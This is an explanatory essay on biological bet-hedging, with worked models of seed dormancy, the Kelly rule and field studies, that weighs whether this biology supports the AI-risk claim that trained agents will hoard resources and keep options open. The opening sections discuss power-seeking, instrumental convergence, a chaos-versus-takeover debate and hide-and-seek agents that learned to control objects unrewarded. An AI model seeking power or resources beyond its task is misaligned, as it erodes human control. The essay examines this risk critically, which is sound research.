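# Bet-hedging, variability selection and whether unpredictable environments favor flexible, resource-reserving agents

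## The argument from evolution to artificial agents

Organisms have evolved various ways to cope with unpredictable environments. Some desert plants shed seeds that germinate in different years, so one drought cannot kill them all. Biologists call this bet-hedging, in which a genetic type leaves fewer surviving offspring on average, but their number varies less from one generation to the next. Small birds put on extra fat before winter nights when the cold is hard to predict. According to the paleoanthropologist Richard Potts's variability selection hypothesis, growing environmental instability also favored adaptability in human ancestors.

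Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence expect something similar of machines. They think that capable AI systems will keep their options open and gather resources, whatever goals those systems have. The biology seems to support them, by an argument with four steps:

1. Unpredictable environments, meaning those whose future state an organism cannot infer from the signals it has, favor flexible organisms.
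2. Flexibility includes keeping options open and holding reserves.
3. Training or selecting AI systems under unpredictability works in a relevantly similar way to natural selection.
4. So AI systems that come out of such a process will tend to seek options and gather resources.

In *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv come close to connecting the biological and artificial halves of this argument. They observe that the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and the money in a person's bank account all measure how many options the creature has. They propose a general measure, empowerment, which is the maximum amount of information an agent could send through its actions to its own later sensor readings. An agent whose actions can reliably produce eight distinguishable readings has an empowerment of log₂ 8 = 3 bits, while an agent whose actions all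 lead to the same reading has none. They suggest that evolution might push organisms toward states of high empowerment, and that this general drive might then turn into specialized ones. Their demonstrations, which include a cart that balances a pole, assume that the agent maximizes empowerment, so they show that useful behavior can follow from such a drive but not whether selection or training would produce the drive.

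The argument matters because of a dispute about foresight. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), from the research group AI Impacts, sets out one side. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting conditions grow until prediction fails, however intelligent the predictor. In pinball, for example, the reply *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* says that uncertainty grows about fivefold at each collision, so an error of a thousandth of a millimeter in the ball's position becomes about 39 centimeters after eight collisions. A scheme for taking power that needs a long chain of exact predictions would fail for the same reason, so chaos looks like an obstacle to any machine with large ambitions.

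Limited foresight might also be a reason to seek power. *Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing 2023) compares two people taking a bus to the airport, one of whom carries money for a taxi. Neither can know whether the bus will break down, but the one with the money can still get to the airport if it does. According to the reply about chaos, an agent can also sometimes control what it cannot predict. A double pendulum swings chaotically, for example, but a fast vibration can hold it steadily upright. A commenter on the post *Superintelligence is not omniscience* pointed out a more modest response to ignorance, which is that a capable system could simply make plans that do not depend on predicting unpredictable things. The analogy with evolution, if it holds, might help show whether an agent with limited foresight should gather resources or keep to the more predictable parts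 of the world.

### Selection and training

Natural selection happens wherever individuals differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and those differences affect how many offspring survive. Types that leave more surviving offspring then become more common. Nobody has to intend this result, and the organisms need not understand it.

A genotype is the genetic type an individual carries, which its relatives may share, while a phenotype is the set of traits the individual shows, such as the thickness of its coat. Biologists often measure an individual's fitness by its number of surviving offspring. When environments fluctuate between generations, they need genotype fitness, the number of surviving copies a genotype leaves per generation. Because copies multiply, a genotype's long-run growth depends on the geometric mean of its results across generations (the nth root of the product of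 n outcomes), and one generation without survivors ends the line however well it did in the others.

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and feedback. At each step the agent observes its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and in modern systems a neural network with adjustable parameters usually embodies that rule. Training changes the parameters so that actions that led to more reward become more probable. The target is the expected return, the average over many attempts of the total reward

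r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Training resembles natural selection in that both build on whatever succeeded before and can produce behavior that nobody designed. But an agent that scores zero in one attempt does not die out, as a lineage without offspring would, because the zero is averaged with its other scores. The analogy is stronger where a market or a developer keeps some AI systems and discards others, since there is then a population of competing variants. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) raises the possibility that competitive pressure among many deployed agents may favor those with certain goals. Even then, the favored goals need not involve keeping reserves.

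### Four properties of an environment

The word "unpredictable" in the opening premise runs together several features of an environment that can vary independently.

One way environments differ is in how much they vary. The temperature of a desert surface that is hot at noon and freezing at night varies more than the temperature inside a deep cave.

The speed of environmental change also matters, and it has to be measured relative to an organism's lifetime. The yearly cycle of seasons spans twelve generations of a fly with a one-month generation time, but a tree with a generation time of fifty years goes through fifty cycles in one generation.

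Signals also differ in reliability. Day length in temperate regions is a good guide to the coming season. *Bet-hedging and variability in plant development* gives sporadic rain in semi-arid climates as an example of a poor signal, because water now does not indicate how much water a plant will have later.

The last property is grain. An environment is coarse-grained when relatives all face the same conditions, as when a regional drought hits every seed of a genotype in the same year. It is fine-grained when each generation samples many conditions at once, as when seeds land in separate patches, some damp and some dry. Grain depends partly on what the organism does. Haaland, Wright and colleagues (2018) explain in *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* that dispersal in space and dormancy in time both make the environment finer-grained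 for a genotype by spreading it over more conditions.

In *Evolutionary tipping points in the capacity to adapt to environmental change*, Botero, Weissing and colleagues (2015) used a computer simulation to vary the speed of environmental change and the reliability of cues separately. The organisms lived for five time steps in a changing temperature. Seven inherited traits determined how much insulation each organism grew and whether the amount depended on a cue. The correlation between the cue and the coming temperature could range from 0 (no information) to 1 (perfect information). When temperatures were random and the cue was uninformative, populations evolved to ignore the cue and grow a fixed amount of insulation suited to the average temperature. When the cue was perfect, the organisms adjusted their insulation to it.

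The same contrast appeared when the researchers replaced random temperatures with a smooth, repeating cycle. An outside observer recording the temperature could have forecast the cycle indefinitely, but it was unpredictable to the organisms because they had no signal that tracked it. They evolved no plasticity (the capacity of one genotype to develop or behave differently in response to a signal).

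Where signals were poor, the outcome depended on how fast the environment changed. When a cycle took very many generations, mutation let the average phenotype follow the climate with a lag, although no individual was flexible. When a cycle lasted about three generations, so that each individual experienced only part of it, genotypes evolved to produce heavily and lightly insulated offspring at random. When the cycle was so fast that every individual experienced all of it, a single intermediate phenotype evolved again. The simulation in *Evolution of anticipatory effects mediated by epigenetic changes* had the same main result, with plasticity evolving consistently once predictability reached 0.3, as long as the environment did not change too slowly. The exact threshold depends on how much the modeler assumed plasticity reduces fitness.

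These results fit poorly with the premise that unpredictable environments favor flexible organisms. In the models, the most adjustable individuals evolve where the environment changes fast but good signals make it fairly predictable. Without those signals, rigid individuals evolve instead.

Uncertainty does not always make organisms cautious. In another simulation study, *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*, Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2019) found that a preference for risky payoffs evolved in fine-grained environments. Selection favors this preference when fitness rises at an increasing rate with the payoff, as it might for an animal that cannot breed without one large success.

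Environmental variation can also fail to produce flexible organisms. *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XIII. Interactions with developmental instability* lists several possible outcomes of varied environments, including a split into several genotypes, each with a fixed phenotype suited to its own conditions. The ecologist Richard Levins asked why every species is not a flexible generalist, given that every natural environment varies. *The problem of mediocre generalists* repeats his answer that adapting to many conditions must have a disadvantage, because otherwise specialists would have disappeared.

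### Five things called flexibility

The term "flexibility" is no more precise than "unpredictable." It covers at least five responses, some belonging to a lineage and others to an individual.

Bet-hedging provides flexibility at the level of the lineage. One genotype produces different kinds of offspring, so that some suit whatever conditions arise. A desert plant's seeds, for example, are flexible only as a set, because they germinate in different years and any seed that germinates in a dry year dies.

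When an individual benefits from the reserves it carries, biologists call this insurance to distinguish it from bet-hedging. Haaland and colleagues describe small birds in winter, which must be light to escape predators by day but need fat to burn for warmth at night. These birds store more fat when temperatures are more variable or food is less certain.

Broad tolerance is also an individual trait, since a single generalist can cope adequately with many conditions. But its advantage may show only in the steadier population size of the whole lineage, so some biologists classify it as conservative bet-hedging. *Bet-hedging as a complex interaction among developmental instability, environmental heterogeneity, dispersal* describes that label as somewhat confusing.

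A plastic organism inherits the capacity to change in response to its environment, and the change itself happens in the individual. Some of these changes are reversible, but *High Capacity for Physiological Plasticity Occurs at a Slow Rate in Ectotherms* gives an example of one that is not, the protective armor that some zooplankton grow in response to the threat of predators.

Finally, learning adjusts an animal's behavior through its own experience, although the ability to learn is inherited. Learning can adapt behavior to conditions that no ancestor met, but what an animal learns is lost when it dies unless others copy it.

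*Facing environmental predictability with different sources of epigenetic variation* reports that organisms can combine plastic responses to signals with random variation among individuals, and that the proportions depend on how uncertain the environment is.

The premise that flexibility includes keeping options open and holding reserves is true of stored fat, more or less by definition, but it describes the other strategies poorly. A plant that spreads out its germination dates irrevocably commits different seeds to different dates. Zooplankton that act on a signal give up their other options. A generalist may hold no stores at all. So the literature on bet-hedging, however solid, lends little support to a prediction that a single AI system would hoard money or computing power. A closer counterpart would be a population of dissimilar AI systems, none of which need be acquisitive. Evidence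 about reserves and learning bears more directly on a single agent, but a bird's fat is also a modest precedent. The bird stores a limited amount, because weight is dangerous, and it does not stop other birds from eating.

### Two routes to an option-seeking machine

Suppose that an AI system does turn out to gather resources. It could have come to do so in two quite different ways.

Training might instill a disposition to hold on to things because agents that did so scored better. The agent need not understand why this helps, just as a bird can store food without understanding starvation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes agents that researchers trained to play hide-and-seek. The agents earned points only for hiding or finding, yet they learned to control objects in the arena. This shows that a tendency to seek control of useful objects can arise without any direct reward for controlling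 them. It is weaker evidence for a general tendency to keep options open, because controlling those objects helped the agents score in that game.

Alternatively, the agent might arrive at the same behavior by reasoning that money, information or continued operation would help it reach its goal if something went wrong. It can draw this conclusion without having trained in an unpredictable environment. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists resources and open options among the proposed convergent instrumental goals, which are things useful for a very wide range of further ends. Tarsney accepts a version of this reasoning with limited predictive power, while Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defenses of instrumental convergence is strong enough to ground the argument for catastrophic risk.

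The best-known mathematical work on the subject fits neither route exactly. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues asked which actions are optimal for most reward functions. Their theorems concern optimal policies, those that achieve the highest possible return, and the researchers left learned policies for future work. According to *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026), later research has connected the theory to trained agents, under simplifying assumptions.

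Evolutionary evidence bears mainly on whether training gives an agent a disposition to hold reserves. An agent could also reason that reserves are useful, and this would be true even if bet-hedging had never evolved, since a traveler with taxi money would still be better placed than one without. The two routes predict different behavior. Suppose we move an agent from a world of frequent shortages to one where supplies never fail, and tell it so. If it gathered reserves because it had worked out that it might need them, it should stop, provided it believes what it is told. If it gathered them out of ingrained habit, it may keep hoarding, at least until further training removes the habit.

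## How bet-hedging works

### Multiplication and the geometric mean

Bet-hedging is advantageous because populations grow by multiplication. In *Daniel Bernoulli (1738)*, Stearns (2000) gives the example of a family in which two children each have three children, making six grandchildren.

Two hypothetical types of annual plant, which live for one year, grow in a place where good and bad years are equally likely and no signal shows which is coming. Type A plants leave an average of 4 surviving offspring each in a good year and 0.2 in a bad year (one for every five plants). Type B plants leave 1.5 in a good year and 1.0 in a bad one. Type A has the higher arithmetic mean, 2.1 against 1.25. But a good year and a bad year together multiply type A's numbers by 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, and type B's by 1.5 × 1.0 = 1.5. The square roots of these products are the geometric means, 0.89 and 1.22 per year. After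 ten good years and ten bad ones, in any order, a thousand type A plants have declined to about 107, while a thousand type B plants have grown to about 57,700.

The arithmetic mean still gives the expected number of type A plants, averaged over every possible sequence of years. After twenty years, that number is 2.1²⁰, or about 2.8 million, times the starting number. More than a third of that average comes from the one sequence, out of 1,048,576, in which all twenty years are good. Type A shrinks in about 59% of the sequences, and that percentage approaches 100 as the number of years increases. Lewontin and Cohen (1969), in *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment*, found that the expected size of a population can grow without limit while its extinction becomes almost certain.

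Evolution follows the typical sequence because, over a long time, good and bad years come up about as often as their probabilities suggest. The type that grows fastest under those proportions therefore outnumbers the others in almost every long sequence, as Donaldson-Matasci, Lachmann and Bergstrom (2008) explain in *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty*. We can write its long-run growth rate as an average of logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

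r = p ln(R_good) + (1 − p) ln(R_bad)

Here p is the probability of a good year, and R_good and R_bad are the numbers of surviving offspring per individual in good and bad years. The geometric mean is eʳ. Logarithms give more weight to losses than to gains of the same size. For example, a fall from 1 to 0.5 cancels a rise from 1 to 2.

Biologists often use an approximation that shows the cost of variation directly:

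geometric mean ≈ μ − σ²/2μ

where μ is the arithmetic mean and σ² is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Stearns compares a genotype that leaves 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 offspring in successive generations with one that leaves 1, 4, 1, 4, 1, 4. Both average 2.5, but after six generations the steadier one has 216 descendants and the other has 64. The formula gives 2.45 and 2.05 for their geometric means, close to the true values of 2.45 and 2.00. It breaks down when the swings are large. For type A above it gives 1.24, which would mean healthy growth in a type that is dying out.

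### Cohen's seeds

Cohen (1966), in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment*, applied this reasoning to annual plants. A seed can germinate, producing more new seeds in good years than in bad ones, or stay dormant in the soil, where some seeds decay. Cohen calculated the fraction that should germinate each year to maximize long-run growth.

In the simplest version, a fraction G of the seeds germinates. In a good year, which has probability p, each germinated seed yields Y new seeds. In a bad year it yields none. All the dormant seeds survive. For each seed that a lineage has at the start of the year, it then has at the end:

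- in a good year, (1 − G) + GY = 1 + G(Y − 1) seeds;
- in a bad year, 1 − G seeds.

The long-run growth rate is therefore

r(G) = p ln[1 + G(Y − 1)] + (1 − p) ln(1 − G)

Raising G helps in good years and hurts in bad ones. The growth rate is highest where a small further increase would do exactly as much harm as good:

p(Y − 1)/[1 + G(Y − 1)] = (1 − p)/(1 − G)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in G gives

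G = (pY − 1)/(Y − 1)

If good and bad years are equally likely and a germinated seed yields five seeds in a good year, the best fraction of seeds to germinate is (2.5 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.375. The table compares this fraction with some alternatives.

| Fraction germinating | Seeds after a good year, per seed | Seeds after a bad year, per seed | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
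| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.375 | 2.5 | 0.625 | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.25 | 2.13 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |

The arithmetic mean rises with G up to G = 1, where every seed germinates and the first bad year ends the lineage. A lineage with that strategy has a one in 1,024 chance of lasting ten years. At G = 0.75 the lineage survives but doesn't grow in the long run, because each bad year cancels the gain from a good one. At G = 0.375 it grows by a quarter per year in the long run, even though its arithmetic mean is more than a third below the maximum.

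The formula applies only if pY is greater than 1. Otherwise a germinating seed produces no more than one seed on average, and all the seeds should stay dormant. When the yield in good years is very large, the best fraction approaches p. With Y = 100 and p = 0.5, it is 0.495. If only a fraction s of the dormant seeds survives each year, the same derivation gives G = (pY − s)/(Y − s). Waiting is then riskier, so more seeds should germinate. With Y = 5 and p = 0.5, the best fraction is 44% if half the dormant seeds die each year.

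Hedging is also favored only if bad years are bad enough. Suppose a germinated seed yields 0.8 seeds in a bad year instead of none, and all dormant seeds survive. If every seed germinates, the geometric mean is √(5 × 0.8) = 2, and holding any seeds back would lower it. Keeping some seeds dormant raises the geometric mean only if the harmonic mean of the yields (the reciprocal of their average reciprocal) is below the survival rate of dormant seeds. The harmonic mean is very sensitive to low values, so the yields in the worst years matter most, and an environment can vary a great deal without favoring hedging if those yields are not low enough.

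### The same rule in gambling and shipping

In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published a rule for gamblers that is the same as Cohen's. Suppose a gambler stakes a fraction f of their money on a bet that pays back Y per unit staked with probability p, and nothing otherwise. For each unit they started with, they have 1 − f + fY after a win and 1 − f after a loss. These are the expressions for the seeds with f in place of G, so the best stake is again (pY − 1)/(Y − 1). The staked money corresponds to the germinating seeds, and the money held back corresponds to the dormant ones.

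A gambler who wants the highest expected wealth should bet everything whenever pY is greater than 1, and will sooner or later lose it all. According to *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (Tal and Tran, 2020), the mathematician Leo Breiman proved in 1961 that a gambler who follows Kelly's rule eventually gets ahead of anyone with an essentially different strategy, by an ever larger factor. Yet many gamblers find the rule too risky and stake less than it recommends. The seed example has a similar risk, since five bad years in a row would cut even the best-hedged lineage by 90%.

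Kelly thought the rule might apply outside gambling if profits can be reinvested and the investor can vary the amount staked. Reinvestment makes the outcomes multiply. When someone bets one dollar from their salary every day, whatever happened the day before, their wins and losses add instead, so they should judge the bet by its arithmetic mean.

Stearns traces the idea of judging a risk by its geometric mean to the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 described a merchant called Caius with goods in Amsterdam that would be worth 10,000 rubles in St. Petersburg. Five ships in a hundred are lost on the way, and insurance costs 800 rubles. The average loss is 500 rubles, so insurance makes Caius 300 rubles poorer on average. If x is the rest of his fortune, the geometric mean of his wealth without insurance is (x + 10,000)^0.95 × x^0.05, which Bernoulli compared with the x + 9,200 he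 would be certain to have with it. The two are equal when x is about 5,043 rubles, so Caius should insure if he has less than that and take the risk if he has more. Bernoulli also advised dividing goods into several portions instead of exposing them all to one danger.

Caius and a desert plant have different reasons for caution, however. Bernoulli's argument concerned how much an extra ruble is worth to someone with a given fortune. A plant need not value anything, and the geometric mean matters for it only because its number of descendants multiplies from one generation to the next.

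### Safe individuals and varied offspring

A genotype can reduce the variation between its good and bad years in more than one way. Starrfelt and Kokko (2012), in *Bet-hedging*, discuss a standard example with four plant genotypes in a place where dry and wet years are equally likely. One produces dry-year specialists and another produces wet-year specialists. The third produces generalists, which do moderately well in any year. The fourth produces both kinds of specialist at random, 44% suited to dry years and 56% to wet years. None of the plants can adjust to the year's conditions. The table gives the genotypes' success on a scale where the best result in any year is 1.

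| Genotype | Dry year | Wet year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry-year specialist | 1 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.762 |
| Wet-year specialist | 0.6 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.775 |
| Generalist | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| Mixture of specialists | 0.776 | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.795 |

The generalist has the lowest arithmetic mean but would still replace either specialist. It is a conservative bet-hedger, because each individual gives up the chance of a great year to avoid a terrible one. Hughes, in *Minimal-Risk Seed Heteromorphism*, gives the thistle *Carlina vulgaris* as a real example, because it flowers earlier in life than would be best on average. The mixture of specialists is a diversified bet-hedger, like Cohen's plant with its germinating and dormant seeds. It beats all the others here, although about half of its individuals are the wrong type for the year they live in.

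Starrfelt and Kokko describe both kinds of hedging with one formula. The variance that matters for long-run growth is the variance of the genotype's average success from year to year, and it equals

ρσ²

where σ² is now the variance in success that a single individual faces, and ρ is the correlation between the success of two random members of the genotype in the same year. If ρ is 1, they all do well or badly together. If it is 0, one plant's success gives no clue to another's. Putting this into the earlier approximation gives

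geometric mean ≈ μ − ρσ²/2μ

A genotype can therefore make up for a lower arithmetic mean by reducing σ², ρ or both. The generalist reduces σ² to zero. For the wet-year specialist, σ² is 0.04 and ρ is 1. The mixture has almost the same σ², about 0.042, but its ρ is only about 0.01 because the same rain helps some siblings and harms others. Individuals in the mixture face slightly more risk than wet-year specialists, but the genotype as a whole faces almost none.

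Starrfelt and Kokko conclude that conservative and diversified hedging are two ends of a continuum. The mixture, for instance, has a lower individual variance and a lower correlation than the dry-year specialist.

In an unpredictable climate, whether a genotype evolves to produce similar offspring or sharply different ones depends largely on how well an intermediate individual can do. In a model by Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues, frogs lay eggs in ponds that may dry up. Tadpoles that take longer to become frogs grow larger and have more offspring, but they die if their pond dries first. Ponds last longer in wet years, so no single growing time is best every year. If the best single compromise falls between 34 and 48 days, a genotype does better by producing some tadpoles that take 34 days and the rest that take 48. If the best compromise falls between 32 and 34 days, it does best when all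 its tadpoles take the same time.

### Shared and separate risks

The correlation ρ also explains why most dangers give an organism hardly any reason to hedge. In Cohen's model, every germinating seed meets the same weather. Suppose instead that each seed lands in its own patch, and each patch independently has a 50% chance of a good year. If a genotype has 10,000 seeds and all germinate, about 5,000 succeed and produce five seeds each, so the genotype ends the year with about 25,000 seeds, give or take a few hundred. It multiplies by about 2.5 every year. If only 37.5% of its seeds germinated, it would multiply by about 1.56. The best fraction to germinate has risen from 0.375 to 1, even though each seed's odds are the same as before.

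Starrfelt and Kokko argue that spreading eggs among nests doesn't help a genotype in a large population if the nests fail independently. Suppose a mother lays two eggs where each nest has a 50% chance of flooding, independently of the others. If she puts both eggs in one nest, she ends up with either no surviving young or two. If she uses two nests, she has a 25% chance of no survivors, a 50% chance of one and a 25% chance of two. She averages one survivor either way, but her results vary less with two nests. In a large population, however, the failures of one-nest mothers balance their successes in every generation, so their genotype does just as well.

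Schreiber (2015), in *Unifying Within- and Between-Generation Bet-Hedging Theories*, calculated how much such independent risks matter. In a population that stays at N individuals, and whose average number of surviving offspring is close to one, selection tends to favor the genotype with the highest value of

μ − ρσ²/2 − (1 − ρ)σ²/N

The middle term is the penalty for shared risk, which does not depend on population size. The last term is the penalty for independent risk, which shrinks as the population grows. The variance in surviving young is 1 for the one-nest mother and 0.5 for the two-nest mother. With independent floods and a population of 1,000, the advantage of using two nests is therefore equivalent to 0.5/1,000 = 0.0005 extra offspring. If building the second nest reduces the mother's average number of surviving young by more than that, or one in 2,000, selection acts against it.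 For similar reasons, Starrfelt and Kokko doubt that bet-hedging alone can explain why females in many species mate with several males.

A second nest would not help against a flood that covered the whole region either. The mother would need her eggs to fare differently in the same flood, for example by laying one on higher ground. Seeds fare differently in the same drought when some of them stay dormant.

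In many real environments, individuals' risks are only partly shared. Schreiber worked through a variant of the dry and wet example in which the wet-year specialist has a slightly higher arithmetic mean than a mixture of 25% dry-year and 75% wet-year specialists. The wet-year specialist wins at any population size if wet and dry places are scattered and every year has the same proportion of each, but the mixture wins in large populations if whole years are wet or dry for everyone. In a population of 500, the mixture wins when the correlation between the conditions that two individuals experience exceeds about 0.4. This threshold is higher in smaller populations.

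Dispersal also lowers ρ, and Starrfelt and Kokko point out that this reduces the benefit of dormancy or varied offspring. A species that disperses well may need little other hedging, even in a very changeable climate.

### Small populations

The geometric mean predicts which type wins in the long run in a very large population, but another type can do better over shorter periods. When a type makes up most of a population, a good year can hardly increase its share, while a bad year can reduce it a lot. This gives rare types an advantage. Starrfelt and Kokko calculate that the dry-year specialist's share should increase on average whenever it is below 44%, although this type has a lower geometric mean than the wet-year specialist and would eventually lose. Stearns cites a warning by the economist Paul Samuelson that when disasters are rare, types that take risks may outcompete cautious ones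 for hundreds or even thousands of generations.

Small populations can also die out in the short run. Mendívil-Carboni, Mazo and Dinis (2026), in *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments*, simulated selection in such populations. The environment switched at random between good and harsh conditions. Fast individuals multiplied quickly in good conditions but died quickly in harsh ones, while others multiplied slowly and were hard to kill. Each individual inherited a probability that its offspring would be of the fast type, and this probability occasionally mutated. The population size was capped, at 100 in the main simulations.

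When each strategy was tested by itself, without mutation, long-run growth was highest when about 80% of offspring were of the fast type, but extinction was least likely when almost none were. With mutation, the population settled between these two strategies. Raising the population limit moved the evolved strategy toward the one with the fastest growth, because a small difference in growth rate matters much more in a large population, and a large population needs a longer run of harsh conditions to die out. The pattern was the same when mutations were small steps. It also held when each type could multiply in only one of the two environments, though the population then had to be larger to get near the fastest growth.

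Whenever a population died out, the researchers started another run and averaged over the whole series, so strategies that delayed extinction had more weight in the average. Part of the shift toward safety therefore comes from populations lasting longer, and that part does not show that cautious individuals outcompete bold ones in the same population. The model also gave the organisms no way to sense their environment, and nobody has yet tested its predictions on real populations.

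Tal and Tran treated the problem as a contest between two lineages, won by the one that is larger after a given number of generations without having fallen below an extinction threshold. With no threshold or a low one, Kelly's rule was the only strategy that neither lineage could improve on if both used it, however many generations the contest lasted. With higher thresholds, sometimes a different strategy had this property, sometimes several did, and sometimes none did.

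Small populations do not always favor caution. Calvo, Muñoz and Galla (2024), in *Navigating Uncertainty*, modeled a single mutant in an established population whose members get the same payoff in every environment. If the mutant's average payoff is higher than theirs, it usually has a better chance of taking over when its payoff varies less, even if that lowers its average somewhat. If its average payoff is lower, a more variable payoff can sometimes improve its chances, especially when the environment changes slowly. Such a mutant would probably lose if its payoff were constant, but a long favorable spell might let it replace every competitor before conditions worsen. Payoffs in this model do not translate directly into numbers of offspring, so the finding does not contradict the rule that variation in fitness lowers long-run growth.

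### What selection favors in a bet-hedger

In Cohen's example, a seed that germinates leaves 2.5 seeds on average and a seed that stays dormant leaves only itself, so germinating maximizes each seed's expected offspring. But selection favors a particular fraction of seeds germinating, and that fraction is a property of the genotype, not of any single seed. A mutant whose seeds all germinated would multiply by 5 in each good year, compared with 2.5 for the hedger, and so would double its numbers relative to the hedger each time, but the first bad year would wipe it out.

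The fraction of seeds that germinates does not change with the odds of a good year unless new mutations arise and spread. Suppose the climate worsened so that only one year in five was good. Germination would then bring no gain even on average, since pY would be 1, and the best strategy would be for every seed to stay in the soil. But a lineage that had evolved under the old climate would keep germinating 37.5% of its seeds each year and would shrink by about 18% a year in the long run. Kelly's gambler, by contrast, could recalculate the stake as soon as the odds changed.

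Each seed in the soil is a separate individual that happens not to have germinated yet. No plant has put these seeds aside for its own use or can draw on them when it is short of water, so they are not a reserve like the money a gambler keeps in their pocket.

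## Evidence that organisms hedge their bets

### What a demonstration requires

It is easier to show that bet-hedging can evolve in a model than to show that a real organism does it. A plant whose seeds germinate in different years may be hedging, but some of the seeds may lie too deep to sprout or may need better weather. To rule out these explanations, a biologist needs evidence that the trait lowers arithmetic mean fitness but raises geometric mean fitness by reducing variation in fitness between generations, and that the environment is coarse-grained and unpredictable.

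Bet-hedging is hard to demonstrate mainly because it takes many years of observation. Hedging is a disadvantage in ordinary years and helps only in bad ones. If each year has a one in ten chance of disaster, a three-year study has a 73% chance of seeing no disasters, and a fifteen-year study still has a 21% chance.

In 2011 Andrew Simons, a biologist at Carleton University in Ottawa, published a review of about 100 papers on possible bet-hedging in microorganisms, plants, insects, birds and reptiles. He sorted evidence into six categories, which *Serotoninergic Modulation of Phototactic Variability Underpins a Bet-Hedging Strategy in Drosophila melanogaster* lists from the weakest to the strongest:

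1. a description of a trait that might be bet-hedging;
2. measurements of how much the relevant part of the environment varies;
3. evidence that the variability of the trait depends on genotype;
4. evidence that the different forms of the trait differ in fitness;
5. experiments showing that the trait raises geometric mean fitness in a fluctuating environment;
6. a match between the amount of hedging that theory predicts and the amount that the organism shows.

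The fruit-fly study applies this scale to its own results. Individual flies differ in how strongly light attracts them, and strains from Finland and Kenya differ in how variable their members are, even after living in the laboratory. Light and temperature fluctuate more in Finland. This gives the study evidence in the first three categories, but it had not established that a fly's attraction to light affects its survival or reproduction.

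Only 12 of the 100 papers Simons reviewed showed that the supposed bet-hedging traits were adaptive, according to *Bet-hedging 'key to natural selection'* (Salleh, 2011). Only those 12 could have met the sixth standard. Simons saw this as a reason to study bet-hedging more, and still thought it could be much more important than biologists had supposed.

A weak case for bet-hedging usually leaves open one of three simpler explanations. The trait may be a plastic response to a signal that the researcher has overlooked. It may vary because the organism cannot develop more precisely. Or it may benefit each individual, so that selection would favor it even in a constant environment. *Bet Hedging in Yeast by Heterogeneous, Age-Correlated Expression of a Stress Protectant* gives stricter criteria for microbes. The cells must be genetically identical, so that mutation cannot explain their differences,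 and they must be able to switch back and forth between forms. The environment must also change in such a way that sensing and responding to the change would, on balance, lower the cells' fitness.

### Seeds in desert soil

Cohen's model predicts that species facing riskier years should germinate a smaller fraction of their seeds at once. Lawrence Venable and his colleagues tested this on winter annuals at Tumamoc Hill, in Arizona's Sonoran Desert. These plants sprout after the autumn and winter rains, set seed in spring and die. According to *bet hedging seed banks*, the Desert Laboratory's summary of the work, 21 years of records show that rainfall in the growing season drives the variation in reproduction, and that some species are much more sensitive to this rainfall than others. The more sensitive species germinate a smaller fraction of their seeds, as the model predicts.

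This comparison covers plants in their natural environment over enough years to include many bad ones. But species differ in ways besides their sensitivity to rain, and any of those differences could also affect germination.

Plasticity is another possible explanation. In *Seed Germination in Desert Annuals*, Clauss and Venable (2000) studied several populations of the desert plant *Plantago insularis* from places with different rainfall. They pointed out that bet-hedging models generally predict one best germination fraction for a population, while the fraction in real populations varies with conditions such as the amount of water and the date.

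Simons (2014) argues that plasticity and bet-hedging should evolve together because most environments vary in both predictable and unpredictable ways, although researchers had mostly studied the two separately. Jennifer Gremer, Sarah Kimball and Venable later examined both in 12 of the Sonoran species. They used the long-term records to calculate which germination fractions would have given the fastest population growth, and these agreed well with the fractions they observed. The plants also benefited from adjusting their germination to conditions, but those conditions predicted the coming season imperfectly, so dormancy still helped protect against bad years.

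The theory fit *Clarkia xantiana*, a winter annual from California, less well. *Bet hedging is not sufficient to explain intraspecific variation in germination patterns* (Siegmund, Moeller and colleagues, 2022) used 15 years of monitoring and three years of germination experiments in 20 populations. Keeping some seeds dormant raised long-term fitness in only 7 of them. The model's optimal germination fractions were two to five times higher than those in the field, and populations facing greater risks did not keep more of their seeds dormant.

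These plants therefore leave more seeds in the soil than the hedging model predicts. The model may have overestimated the best germination rate for at least two reasons. A record that missed some of the worst years would make germination look safer than it is. The model also left out crowding. If seedlings compete for water and light, a seed that waits can avoid a crowded year, so dormancy can be advantageous for reasons that have little to do with risk. Gremer and Venable had found that germination in the Sonoran annuals was related to the density of seeds in the soil. Siegmund and colleagues conclude that bet-hedging has to be combined with other forces to explain when *Clarkia* germinates.

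### Eggs waiting for a carrot

The carrot cyst nematode, *Heterodera carotae*, is a tiny worm that lives on carrot roots. When a female dies, her body becomes a tough capsule, called a cyst, that protects hundreds of eggs. The young worms can survive inside it for years, and many hatch only when chemicals from carrot roots reach them. These chemicals are a good sign that a carrot is nearby, but the plant must also survive the four or five weeks that the worms need to mature and reproduce.

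Fournet, Fouville and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Evidence of a Bet‐Hedging Strategy in the Carrot Cyst Nematode*, tested whether some eggs delay hatching even when the signal is present. They collected cysts in autumn from three fields in Normandy. Carrots had last grown in one field that year, in another one year earlier, and in the third two years earlier. They soaked 12 cysts from each field in liquid from carrot roots for 30 days, kept them at 4°C for four months, and soaked them again.

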